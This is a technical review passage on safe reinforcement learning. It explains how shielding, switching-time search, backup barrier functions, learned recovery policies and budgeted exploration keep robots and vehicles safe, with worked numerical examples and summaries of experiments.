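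A method that Agrawal, Chen and Panagou introduced in *gatekeeper* (2022) reduces this problem by searching over the time of the switch. It works as follows:

1. A planner or policy supplies a nominal path, the path that the agent would like to follow for the next T_H seconds.
2. For each possible switching time t_s, the program builds a candidate that follows the nominal path until t_s and then the fallback policy for up to T_B seconds.
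3. A candidate is valid if it stays in C for the whole of this time and ends in S₀.
4. The agent commits to the best valid candidate, usually the one with the latest switch. If there is none, it keeps the candidate to which it committed earlier.

The program checks each candidate only over a limited period, but a valid candidate is safe forever because the fallback policy keeps the agent in S₀ after that period. The agent therefore always has a complete safe path to follow, if it started with one. The program for robot arms in *Human-Robot Gym* uses the same principle when it follows its last verified stopping path after a new check fails.

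Agrawal and Panagou also bound how much worse a candidate path can be than the best safe path. If paths are judged by their accumulated deviation from the nominal path, the difference is at most the candidate's own deviation, because no path can deviate by less than zero. All of the candidate's deviation occurs after the switch at t_s, and the program can compute it while it runs. The program searches over only one number, the switching time. For a formation of aircraft that must avoid several danger zones, Agrawal and Panagou found nearly optimal paths in about 1 per cent of the time that a general-purpose optimiser took.

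The search gains almost nothing for the robot in front of the wall, because the robot can keep its speed for at most 0.15 seconds before it has to brake, and waiting never makes a fixed wall easier to avoid. The search helps when an obstacle moves, or when the agent's own path leads to another part of S₀.

Gatekeeper also has to predict the learning agent's actions up to the switch, whereas shielding needs only the next action. An agent that explores at random must therefore draw its random actions in advance and keep to them until the next check. If it updates its policy before then, it must either carry out the old plan or repeat the check.

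### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Both methods execute either the proposed action or the fallback action. In the wall example, a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² results in full braking, although accelerating at 0.9 m/s² would have passed the check. Backup control barrier functions avoid such jumps by changing the proposed action as little as safety requires:

1. The program simulates the fallback policy from the current state and records the safety margin h at every point of the path, for instance the distance to the wall.
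2. It calculates how fast each of these margins would change if the agent took action u now.
3. It admits u only if no margin h shrinks faster than αh per second, where α is a positive number that the designer picks. The last point of the path has to satisfy the same condition for its margin inside S₀.
4. The agent executes the admissible action closest to the proposed one.

The third step lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor forces usually do, each condition is linear in u. The last step is then a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

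In the wall example, the strictest condition comes from the point where the robot would stop, where the margin is the spare distance s = d − v²/4. If the robot accelerates at a, then s changes at the rate −v − va/2. The condition becomes

a ≤ 2αs/v − 2

With s = 0.3, v = 2 and α = 8 per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s², so the method reduces a request for 2 m/s² to a gentle acceleration. When no spare distance is left, the formula gives a ≤ −2, so the robot must brake as hard as it can. Full braking always satisfies the condition because it leaves s unchanged. More generally, the fallback policy's action is admissible everywhere in the recoverable set, so the program always has a solution there.

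The choice of α is a compromise between braking too early and braking too late. With α = 2, the robot must brake at 1.4 m/s² while it still has 0.3 metres to spare. With α = 10, it may accelerate at 1 m/s², but if it does so for 0.1 seconds, it needs 1.3075 metres to stop and hits the wall. The guarantee assumes continuous time, so a robot that acts in steps needs shorter steps or an extra margin. In practice, the program also checks the path at a finite number of points, which must be close enough together.

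### How often each method intervenes

Kim and colleagues compare the three methods by the states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. They prove that gatekeeper accepts every action that shielding accepts. This holds because the switching times that gatekeeper tries include the only one that shielding tests.

If the backup control barrier function method leaves the agent's action unchanged in a state and in all recoverable states close to it, gatekeeper accepts the action as well. This is because the agent can follow its own policy for a short while and remain in the recoverable set, so a switch at the end of that time is safe. The proof does not cover states at the edge of the region where the barrier method is inactive. It also assumes that gatekeeper can try arbitrarily short switching times, whereas a real program tries only multiples of its time step.

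These results compare decisions in a single state. They do not imply that an agent under gatekeeper keeps its own actions more often over a whole run, because each method leads the agent into different states. Kim and colleagues ran two simulations to compare the methods over whole runs.

In the first simulation, a robot had to travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot could hide in a pocket at the side. The safe absorbing set was this pocket and the area around the goal, and the fallback policy drove the robot back to the pocket unless it was already at the goal. In the second simulation, a car drove in a clear lane, with a moving obstacle in the next lane. The car's fallback policy was to change to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials with random starting conditions.

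| | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper | Backup control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Proposed or fallback action | Time of the switch | Closest admissible action |
| Hallway: steps with the proposed action | 55.3% | 87.5% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Hallway: computing time per step | 1.3 ms | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms in parallel | 10.3 ms |
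| Highway: steps with the proposed action | 67.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highway: computing time per step | 2.6 ms | 3.6 ms, or 3.0 ms in parallel | 27.9 ms |

In the hallway, the robot had to pass a stretch from which it could no longer return to the pocket in time but could still reach the goal. Shielding and the barrier method kept the robot out of this stretch, so it went back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached. With Gatekeeper, the robot let the first obstacle pass, and the method then found a candidate that continued to the goal area and switched to the fallback there. On the highway, shielding and the barrier method made the car change lanes unnecessarily. Its own lane was clear, but both methods required that the lane change remain possible.

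The comparison used only five trials per scenario, and both scenarios suit a method that can delay the switch. Dimitra Panagou, who co-wrote the review, also helped to develop gatekeeper. The ordinary controllers in the tests were hand-designed, so their future actions were easier to predict than those of an exploring learner. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding if its search horizon is too short or its grid of switching times too coarse. Any weakness in the fallback policy or the model also affects all three methods.

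### A learned way back

A better fallback policy enlarges the recoverable set, which helps under every switching rule. If the robot could brake at only 1 m/s², its top recoverable speed 1.3 metres from the wall would fall from 2.28 to 1.61 m/s. If it could steer round the wall as well as brake, its top recoverable speed might exceed 2.28 m/s.

A good recovery policy is hard to design by hand for complicated machines, so Yun and colleagues train one to return the agent to their small certified region around an equilibrium, as Bastani had proposed. States from which this policy fails are outside the recoverable set, so a bad policy makes the set smaller but doesn't make the agent unsafe.

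Yun and colleagues train this policy with a reward designed for the purpose. Let b(x) be 1 inside the certified region and 0 elsewhere, and let c(x) be 1 in states that are neither in that region nor failures. The value of taking action u in state x is

Q(x, u) = b(x) + β c(x) Q(x′, u′)

where x′ is the next state, u′ is the policy's action there and β is a discount factor below 1. Because c is 0 after a failure, nothing that happens later can add value. In a deterministic system, Q equals βᴺ if the agent safely arrives in N steps, and 0 if it fails or never arrives. With β = 0.99, an arrival after 10 steps is worth 0.90 and an arrival after 100 steps 0.37. The policy therefore learns first to arrive at all and then to arrive quickly. Speed matters because the fallback path has to reach the certified region within the horizon T.

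A longer horizon would also enlarge the recoverable set, but it adds conditions to the optimisation at every step. Yun and colleagues use backup control barrier functions as their switching rule, which add at least one condition for each additional point on the path.

In the lane-keeping task, the part of the recoverable set outside the certified region measured about 43 per cent larger with a learned backup policy than with a hand-designed one. The car had to follow a winding line that left the permitted lane, and its typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres, with no violations under either policy. In a separate test with a longer horizon, the recoverable set covered 98 per cent of the states from which some policy could have kept the car safe, on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined. This comparison requires computing V, the full set of such states, which is possible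 only for small systems. The learned policy also helped the ten-dimensional quadrotor recover near a ceiling, but nobody knows how much of V the recoverable set leaves out in that case.

The method required a moderate amount of computation. Learning the way back took 14 minutes for the car and 40 minutes for the quadrotor on one graphics processor. When Yun and colleagues added two side walls to the quadrotor's ceiling, the number of conditions rose from 110 to 312, but computing time per decision increased only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. The quadrotor still had no violations in 10,000 simulated flights. However, the certified region has to exist before training begins.

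### When no safe absorbing set is known in advance

A robot in a busy hospital may not know of any place where it can safely stay, because a corner that is free now may soon be in the path of a stretcher. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for such cases that does not require the fallback path to end in a safe absorbing set.

The filter has a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing and moving off in various directions. At each step it simulates each one a few seconds ahead and discards those that would violate a constraint. Each remaining policy yields a barrier condition on the next action, similar to the one described above. The filter picks the policy whose condition leaves the largest range of admissible actions, then changes the proposed action as little as that condition allows. If no policy passes, the robot follows the one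 with the best margin, with no guarantee that it will avoid a failure.

Checking only T seconds ahead loses the induction step, because passing the check now does not imply passing it at the next decision. Suppose the robot in front of the wall checks only the first 0.5 seconds of braking. At 2 m/s it covers 0.75 metres in that time, so at 0.8 metres from the wall the check succeeds. But the robot needs a metre to stop, so if braking is its only option, it can no longer avoid hitting the wall. A tenth of a second later, after braking as hard as possible, it is 0.61 metres from the wall at 1.8 m/s. The next 0.5 seconds of braking would take 0.65 metres, so the check fails, but too late to prevent the collision.

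Kim and colleagues show that the guarantee holds again when every policy in the library leads to a set that it never leaves, each policy's margin function satisfies the barrier condition throughout, and the dynamics and constraints do not change. The policy that the filter chose last time then remains available, which restores the induction.

They also prove that a library path is safe if it stays close enough to a safe path. Suppose the safe path's margin never falls below γ, and the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Any library path that stays within a distance δ of the safe path is then also safe, provided δ is less than γ/L. For example, if L = 1, the safe path's margin is at least 0.5, and the library path is at most 0.4 away, then the library path's margin is at least 0.1. Paths through narrow gaps have small margins, so the library must be large to include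 one close enough. The result holds only over the simulated horizon, and the filter never measures δ while it runs.

Four simulations tested the filter in conditions that changed during the run. In a hospital, stretchers filled the corridor and moved slightly faster than the robot could. On a motorway, a car detected a patch of ice only when it drove onto it. In the two drone tests, moving obstacles surrounded the drone. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the filter without an admissible action. Ranges show the results for different choices of a single fallback policy.

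| Method | Hospital | Ice | Warehouse drone | Drone with nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive shielding | 90 | 73–80 | 77 | 100 |
| gatekeeper | 86 | 76–82 | 68 | 100 |
| Backup control barrier function | 98 | 34–62 | 74 | 15 |
| One policy, no safe absorbing set | 100 | 14–78 | 75 | 1 |
| Library, smallest correction | 96 | 34 | 82 | 16 |
| Library, largest range of actions | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

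The high failure rates of the first three methods do not contradict their proofs, because Kim and colleagues confirmed that each fallback policy was valid under the initial conditions and then let new obstacles or ice invalidate it. In the hospital, the single fallback policy retraced the robot's route, so the robot could not escape a faster stretcher. The library included policies that entered nearby rooms. The tests therefore favour the library by design, and they provide little evidence about environments in which a safe absorbing set stays safe.

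The two versions of the library differ only in how they select a policy. The version that selects for the smallest correction tends to let the robot continue until it has no room to escape, which explains why it did nearly as badly in the hospital as a single policy. In the last drone test, one well-chosen policy without a safe absorbing set already succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, so the library added little.

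On real hardware, the filter steered a small rover among three walking people for three minutes and flew a quadrotor among up to 12 virtual obstacles. The ordinary controllers were again hand-designed. The 12 failures in the hospital show that the check sometimes fails, and even rare failures would matter for an agent that explores over millions of steps.

The designer can keep the full guarantee if the unknown environment is static. The program treats space the sensors have not yet seen as blocked and requires the fallback path to end in a safe absorbing set within the space already seen. As long as the sensors never mistake an obstacle for free space, new observations can only enlarge the permitted space, so a safe fallback path stays safe. Moving obstacles break this guarantee because they can enter space that was free at the last check. The designer then needs a limit on their speed,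 a refuge they cannot enter, or a weaker definition of failure, such as passive safety.

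## Exploring outward from the safe set when the dynamics are unknown

A switching rule requires predicting where an action leads before the agent takes it. An agent that is still learning the dynamics cannot do this for most actions. It knows some safe states and actions and has to enlarge this set, but it must not find out whether a new action is safe by trying it, so before each step outward it needs other evidence that it can return to the safe set.

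### A guaranteed way back

Roderick and colleagues count a state-action pair as safe only if it is *returnable*, meaning that some policy is certain to bring the agent back to the initial safe set without a failure. The recoverable set is usually smaller, because it contains only the states from which one particular policy, the fallback policy, returns the agent in time.

Moldovan and Abbeel, in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to an agent that is unsure how its world works and has a probability distribution over possible worlds. The agent may follow an exploratory policy only if, with a probability that the user chooses, it can always get back to where it started. They also discuss two other safety conditions. A chemical plant might have to keep its expected revenue above its costs while it experiments, and a helicopter might have to stay within flight states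 from which experienced pilots say it would land safely with its controls shut down.

Their experiment uses a grid in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. It can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares next to it. The small grid below has the same rules, with three rows that continue to the right at height 3.

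| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 |

The agent stands on B2 and has seen columns 1 to 3. Stepping down to B3 would reveal three new squares, and stepping to A3 only two, so an explorer that picks the move revealing the most squares will choose B3. If C4 has height 1, the agent can then never climb out, because every square around the pit is two levels higher. It is unharmed and can keep moving within the pit, but it will never see beyond column 5. In Moldovan and Abbeel's experiment, R-max became trapped in such regions.

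Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer moves from s to s′ only if the known part of the map contains a guaranteed route from s′ back to s. At B2, the agent knows no route out of the pit, so it walks along row A to B5 and looks at C4 from there. If C4 has height 2, the agent can use it as a step out of the pit. It may then drop from B2 to B3, because it can get back, though not immediately. If C4 has height 1, the agent may not enter the pit. On the example maps they show, this explorer uncovered the whole region from which it could return.

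Finding the best exploratory policy under such a condition is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain, so an efficient exact method probably does not exist. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan with the average probabilities and subtract a cautious penalty for the uncertainty. This turns the task into a linear programme, which they expect to be practical for grids of 10,000 squares or more.

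### Learning about an action without trying it

The agent on the grid can see a cliff before it steps off, but most dynamics are not visible in advance. A robot cannot see how far it will slide on a wet floor, so it has to infer the distance from trials it already knows to be safe. This requires an assumption about how the results of those trials relate to that distance.

One such assumption is smoothness, meaning that similar actions in similar states have similar results. Suppose a robot has to stop within 1 metre, and it has stopped from 1 m/s in 0.5 metres. The exact relation between speed and stopping distance is unknown, but the robot's designer knows that each additional metre per second adds at most 1.5 metres. From 1.33 m/s, the robot will need at most 1 metre, so it can safely try that speed. The new measurement supports a slightly higher speed, and so on.

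| Speed tried | Measured stopping distance | Highest speed now known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 m/s | 0.500 m | 1.333 m/s |
| 1.333 m/s | 0.889 m | 1.407 m/s |
| 1.407 m/s | 0.990 m | 1.414 m/s |

In this example the robot brakes at 1 m/s², so its true limit is √2, or about 1.414 m/s. It comes very close to this limit in three trials without risking a collision. But if the designer had set the bound to 1 instead of 1.5, the robot would have gone straight from 1 to 1.5 m/s, where it needs 1.125 metres to stop, and hit the wall. The designer could easily have chosen this wrong bound from measurements, because around 1 m/s the stopping distance grows by 1 metre for each extra metre per second of speed. Safe trials alone cannot establish the bound, because it must also hold in the region the agent has not yet visited.

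### Handing over in unfamiliar states

A simple way to use similarity is to let the agent experiment near states it has already visited and let a trusted controller act everywhere else. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, do this in an algorithm called PI-SRL. It requires a baseline policy that is safe but not optimal, and it works as follows:

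1. The agent imitates the baseline policy and stores what it does as a list of cases. Each case contains a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the state's value.
2. In a new state, the agent looks for the nearest case. If the distance is at most θ, the state counts as known, and the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise.
3. If no case is that close, the state counts as unknown. The baseline policy takes over and brings the agent back to known states.
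4. The agent uses what it learns from these variations to improve its list of cases, and it can drop cases that have become useless.

More noise helps the agent discover more but also makes it more likely to damage itself. Without any noise, it repeats safe behaviour and learns nothing new. García and Fernández applied the algorithm to parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business, where the failures to avoid were crashes, a fallen pole and bankruptcy.

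The hand-over helps only if the baseline policy can still recover from the unknown state, and the distance θ does not ensure this. For example, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² can stop from 2 m/s in 1 metre, so it is safe 1.05 metres from a wall. At 2.1 m/s and 1 metre from the wall, it needs 1.10 metres and will crash. The two states are only 0.11 apart in a Euclidean distance that combines metres and metres per second, so with θ = 0.15 the second state would count as known. The turbine agent of Hans and colleagues also stayed close to its past experience by exploring level by level, but before each trial it estimated the worst reward on the way back.

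### Analogous Safe-state Exploration

Roderick and colleagues combine similarity with returnability in an algorithm called Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE). It works in worlds where the number of states is finite and actions have random outcomes. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where the other actions lead.

ASE compares actions by analogy. Suppose a jump from square 10 lands on square 12 with probability 0.9 and on square 11 otherwise, and a jump from square 50 lands on 52 or 51 with the same probabilities. The jumps have no landing square in common, so a direct comparison makes them look completely different. The designer therefore supplies a mapping α that pairs each outcome of one action with the equivalent outcome of the other, here 12 with 52 and 11 with 51. The designer also supplies a bound Δ on the remaining difference:

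Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

where the sum runs over all outcomes s′ of action a in state s, and ã in s̃ is the analogous action. For the two jumps, Δ can be zero. The agent can then practise the first jump where it is harmless and know how the second will go.

The guarantee rests on five assumptions:

1. The agent starts in a known safe set, within which it can get from any state to any other.
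2. The same holds for the set of all returnable state-action pairs.
3. Such journeys do not take too long. Within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the world, the agent arrives with probability at least 1/2.
4. Every outcome that is possible at all has a probability of at least τ, and the agent knows τ.
5. Whenever a returnable action lies at the edge of the current safe set, each step of some way back resembles a step already inside the set, with a difference of at most τ/4.

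The fourth assumption lets the agent rule out outcomes. Before it takes an action, the agent has to know every state it might land in. If an outcome has probability τ, the chance that n trials all miss it is (1 − τ)ⁿ. For τ = 0.1, 132 trials reduce this chance to less than one in a million. For τ = 0.001, the agent needs about 13,800 trials. Without a lower limit on τ, no number of trials would be enough.

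ASE first computes an optimistic policy, the one that would earn the most reward if every uncertainty turned out favourably. If all the states and actions on this policy's likely path are in the safe set, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent tries actions from the safe set that could show, by analogy, that the rest of the path is safe. ASE adds an action to the safe set only when it can show that the action is safe and that the agent can return safely from every outcome. If this exploration has taken the agent off the path, another policy leads it back through the safe set.

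Roderick and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. With the same probability, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy grows at most polynomially with the size of the world and the other parameters. They do not claim that the bound is tight. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, the theorem requires more than four million trials of each action for every state in the world, ignoring constant factors.

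The experiments with ASE, in two simulated worlds, used much more practical settings. In the grid, an action was analogous to the same action in a nearby state. In the platform game, it was analogous to the same action elsewhere on the same type of surface (sand, ice or concrete). ASE was one of the methods that reached no unsafe states in either world. Over five trials, it also took far fewer poor actions than safe versions of R-max and ε-greedy, and fewer than a version of itself that enlarged the safe set in every direction. In the platform game, it practised only on the side of its starting platform where it could learn about the way to the goal.

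These analogies also limit where the agent can go. If the initial safe set had contained only sand, the agent could never have shown that ice was safe, so it would have avoided the ice even if the best route crossed it. A wrong Δ or τ is more serious because it can make a dangerous action look safe.

### SOOPER: a budget for harm

A race car has infinitely many states, so its agent cannot count outcomes separately for each one. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), instead uses neural networks to predict the car's motion. It also defines safety differently, requiring that the expected discounted cost of harmful events in an episode not exceed a budget d.

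The fallback policy is a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. The switching rule works as follows:

1. Several neural networks predict the next state. The spread σ of their predictions measures how uncertain the model is.
2. The program estimates Q(s, a), the cost of taking action a in state s and then following the fallback policy. At every predicted step, it adds a penalty proportional to σ.
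3. Let C be the discounted cost so far in the episode. At time t, the agent takes the learner's action if C + γᵗQ(s, a) < d. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action.

For example, suppose the budget is 10 and γ = 0.99. After 50 steps the agent has used 4 of its budget, and γ⁵⁰ is about 0.605. The learner proposes an action with a Q of 12, made up of a predicted cost of 5 and an uncertainty penalty of 7. The sum is 4 + 0.605 × 12, or about 11.3, which is over budget, so the fallback policy takes over. Later episodes provide data from nearby states, which reduces the penalty to 2. In the same situation the sum is now about 8.2, so the agent takes the learner's action. The set of permitted behaviour has grown without the agent ever taking the action while its estimated cost was over budget.

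The safety proof resembles the induction for known dynamics, but it bounds expected cost. When a learner's action passes the test, the expected total cost is below d if the fallback policy takes over immediately afterwards, so the agent can always fall back within its budget. The fallback policy does not have to end in a safe absorbing set, but one that does is a natural choice because it incurs no further cost once it reaches the set.

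SOOPER trains the learner's policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends when the switching rule would call the fallback policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the fallback policy would have collected from that point, so it learns to avoid switching when it can collect more by continuing. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where σ is large. These visits improve the model, which lowers the penalty in Q and lets the learner's policy act more often. Many earlier methods first enlarge the safe set without regard to reward and then learn the task, whereas SOOPER does both at once.

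Wendl and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best safe policy over N episodes grows no faster than Γ^(7/2)·√N. Γ measures how much information the data can provide about the dynamics, and increases with N. The bound therefore guarantees that the average shortfall per episode approaches zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N, which requires very smooth dynamics.

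A limit on expected cost is a weak form of safety when even one failure is unacceptable. If a crash costs 100 and the budget is 10, a policy that crashes immediately in 9 per cent of episodes is acceptable. Discounting weakens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 adds only 4.9 to the discounted cost, so a policy that crashes at that step in every episode stays within the budget. To exclude such policies, the designer would need a far smaller budget and a discount factor very close to 1. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability in particular states to future work.

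### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including walking, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a race car around obstacles. Among the other methods, SAILR also uses a fallback policy, while CRPO and a primal-dual method limit the expected cost but do not guarantee safety during training. All four started from the same cautious policy, which came from a simulator with different physical properties, such as a different pole length. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost budget throughout training on all five tasks. It also earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget, or more. Each cost was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the budget.

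SOOPER was also trained on a real remote-controlled car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a simple physical simulator. In five repetitions, the car ended up earning roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy, and its measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. In another test on the car, the fallback policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the result was similar. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched tyres gently and still stayed within the budget.

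A further simulation compared two fallback policies on a task in which a robot had to find a small target. One policy had learned to reach a target twice as wide, and the other only braked. Braking kept the cost within the budget, but the agent learned more slowly because a robot that stops gathers little information about where to go. The braking agent used SAILR's switching rule, so the fallback policy was not the only difference. Still, the result suggests that a resting state keeps the agent safe but doesn't guide it, and that a fallback policy that also makes some progress can speed up learning.

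### Recovery-based shielding with Gaussian processes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* limits the probability of failure instead of its average cost. It uses a Gaussian process to predict how the state changes at each step. This statistical model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is small near existing data and grows farther away.

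The fallback policy is the linear controller

u = u_eq − K(x − x_eq)

where x_eq is an equilibrium, u_eq the action that holds the system there, and K a matrix that determines how strongly the controller corrects each deviation. The designer also has to provide a safe absorbing set for this controller.

The switching rule is the same as in model predictive shielding, except that each predicted state is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. Every ellipsoid must lie within the constraint set, and the last one must also lie within the safe absorbing set. Because the controller is linear, the program can calculate the ellipsoids directly instead of simulating many random paths. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 99 per cent confidence, simulation would need about 46,000 paths per check. The calculation is still slow. A check 20 steps ahead took about 1.7 seconds in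 a timing test with a simulated cart and pole.

The permitted risk adds up over all steps. At 1 in 10,000 per step, the theorem guarantees a safety probability of at least 0.98 for an episode of 200 steps. After 50 such episodes, the total permitted risk reaches 1, and the guaranteed safety probability falls to 0. As with repeated stays in the safe absorbing set, the designer has to divide the acceptable risk over all of training. Here this takes no extra computation but makes the agent more cautious.

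The ellipsoids can also be too small, because the method sets their size using the one-dimensional normal distribution, with a default of 3.82 standard deviations for a probability of 0.9999. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of this size contains only 99.4 per cent of a Gaussian distribution. This still gives the intended protection at any one moment for a single flat boundary, such as a maximum pole angle, but it may not be enough for an obstacle or a combination of several limits.

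In ten simulated tasks, the method had no violations at the end of training. The table shows the average return over five runs for five of the tasks, with the probability of safety in brackets where it was below 1. CPO and PPO-Lag only limit the expected cost. The two versions of model predictive shielding were given the exact dynamics and ran without noise.

| Task | Recovery-based shielding | Model predictive shielding | Dynamic version | CPO | PPO-Lag |
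|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, moving to one side | 30.7 | 43.2 | 65.1 | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 | 85.1 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| One obstacle in the way | 22.9 | −1.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0) |
| Two obstacles | 15.5 | −1.1 | 11.3 | 8.6 (0.924) | 33.4 (0) |
| One-legged hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0) |

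Recovery-based shielding did well for a method that has to learn the dynamics, although some differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes had become accurate. The algorithm also begins with data from random actions, so a real machine would need a safe way to collect this data, for example by running the fallback policy with small variations.

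The hopping robot earned its 1,000 points by staying upright and never learned to hop. Its state has 11 dimensions, and its linear controller had a tiny safe absorbing set, so the fallback policy took over at every step. Larger safe sets for such machines would require better fallback policies.

The fallback policy requires some knowledge of the dynamics, so they are less unknown than the method's aim suggests. In the experiments, the controllers came from linear approximations of the simulators' own dynamics. For the hopping robot, 256 simulated runs per candidate set gave evidence, but not proof, that the controller kept the robot inside the set. On a real machine, the designer would need an approximate model that is reliable at least near the equilibrium.

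### What a designer can check

Some of these assumptions affect only how much the agent learns, while others decide whether it stays safe.

| Assumption | Where it matters | If it is false | Can the designer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial set and the fallback policy are safe | All methods | Failure | Yes, near normal operation, by proof or tests |
| Similar states behave similarly, within a known bound | ASE, SOOPER, Gaussian processes | Failure | Data can disprove the bound but not prove it |
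| No possible outcome is rarer than τ | ASE | Failure | No |
| Prediction errors stay within the stated uncertainty | SOOPER, Gaussian processes | Failure | Only where there are data |
| Random disturbances have the assumed form | SOOPER, Gaussian processes | Possible failure | The usual range, but hardly the rare extremes |
| Ways back resemble what the agent already knows | ASE | Less learning | Only as exploration proceeds |
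| The system can restart after each episode | SOOPER | The theorem does not apply | Yes |

Statistical tests of the assumption about disturbances give only limited evidence about safety. Recovery-based shielding assumes that the predicted states follow a Gaussian distribution. Tests with 5,000 samples mostly supported this for the cart and pole, but for the obstacle tasks they rejected it at every step from the twelfth onwards. With so many samples, a test can reject a distribution that is only slightly off, so these rejections do not necessarily mean that the agent was in danger. Passing the test would not prove much either, because safety at the level of 1 in 10,000 depends on rare outcomes that 5,000 samples may not contain. Wendl and colleagues instead tested SOOPER with disturbances that violate its Gaussian assumption, adding uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1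 to 1. The average cost stayed within the budget on all five tasks.

A designer can test a model's stated uncertainty by checking its predictions against trials that were not used to fit it. If the model's 99 per cent confidence intervals miss 5 per cent of the results, its stated uncertainty is too small. The most useful test trials are those at the edge of the explored region, because they most closely resemble the agent's next steps. Even these trials cannot reveal a sudden change further out, such as a patch of ice.

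Physics is often a better source than data for bounds on how quickly the dynamics can change. A motor has a maximum torque, and a robot's mass and tyres limit how its stopping distance depends on speed. Such bounds are usually loose, so the agent explores slowly at first, but they hold even in states it has never visited.

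## Training an agent whose actions are sometimes overruled

When the robot in front of the wall proposes to accelerate, the switching rule makes it brake instead. The learning algorithm must then update the learner's policy from a step with two actions, the one the policy proposed and the one the robot carried out. If the algorithm learns from the wrong one, the agent may keep proposing to accelerate for the rest of its training. The agent may also learn to get itself overruled if the reward it collects under the fallback policy is too high.

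### Four ways to record the event

Let a be the proposed action, b the action that the robot executes instead, s the state, s′ the next state and r the reward. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record, where p is a penalty for having been overruled:

| What the program records | Data |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | (s, a, s′, r) |
| Proposed action with a penalty | (s, a, s′, r − p) |
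| Executed action | (s, b, s′, r) |
| Both | (s, a, s′, r − p) and (s, b, s′, r) |

Recording the proposed action is correct if we treat the switching rule as part of the environment. Proposing to accelerate near a wall then makes the robot brake, and the agent can learn this like any other transition. Recording the executed action correctly describes the robot without the switching rule, since braking in s leads to s′.

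The learning algorithm determines which record works. *On-policy* algorithms, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), learn only from actions chosen by the current policy. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. *Off-policy* algorithms, such as DQN, TD3 and SAC, store past transitions and can also learn from actions that the current policy did not choose.

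Recording the executed action can badly mislead an on-policy algorithm. Suppose the learner's policy draws the robot's acceleration from a normal distribution with mean 1 m/s² and standard deviation 0.2. Each recorded action shifts the mean in proportion to

(recorded action − mean)/variance

multiplied by how much better than expected the outcome was. For an action of the policy's own, one standard deviation above the mean, the fraction is 0.2/0.04 = 5. For full braking at −2 m/s², it is −3/0.04 = −75. If braking cost time and the outcome was worse than expected, the algorithm multiplies −75 by a negative number and raises the mean acceleration. A single overruled step thus pushes the policy towards the wall fifteen times as strongly as an ordinary step with an equally surprising outcome would move it. PPO limits how far the policy can move in one round of updates, but this doesn't correct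 the direction.

If the program records the proposed action, the algorithm links the outcome to the right action, but it may still not learn in which direction to change that action. Suppose the switching rule overrules proposals of both 0.8 and 1.2 m/s², and the robot brakes equally hard each time. The outcomes are the same, so the algorithm cannot learn from them which proposal was closer to being acceptable. A constant penalty has the same weakness as long as every proposal in that state is overruled. A penalty that grows with the distance between a and b avoids this problem. Krasowski and colleagues mention this option for methods that correct an action to the closest safe one.

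An off-policy algorithm can learn from the executed action without that distortion. However, if only the executed action is recorded, the algorithm has no data on the rejected action and has to estimate its value from similar actions. If the estimate is too high, the agent keeps proposing the rejected action. Recording both the proposed and the executed action solves this problem.

As an agent explores outward and its safe set grows, the switching rule starts to accept actions that it used to reject. Stored records of those proposals then become wrong, because they pair accelerating with the effects of braking. Records of executed actions stay correct. The program could delete or relabel the outdated records. The experiments below do not test this, because their switching rules stay fixed during training.

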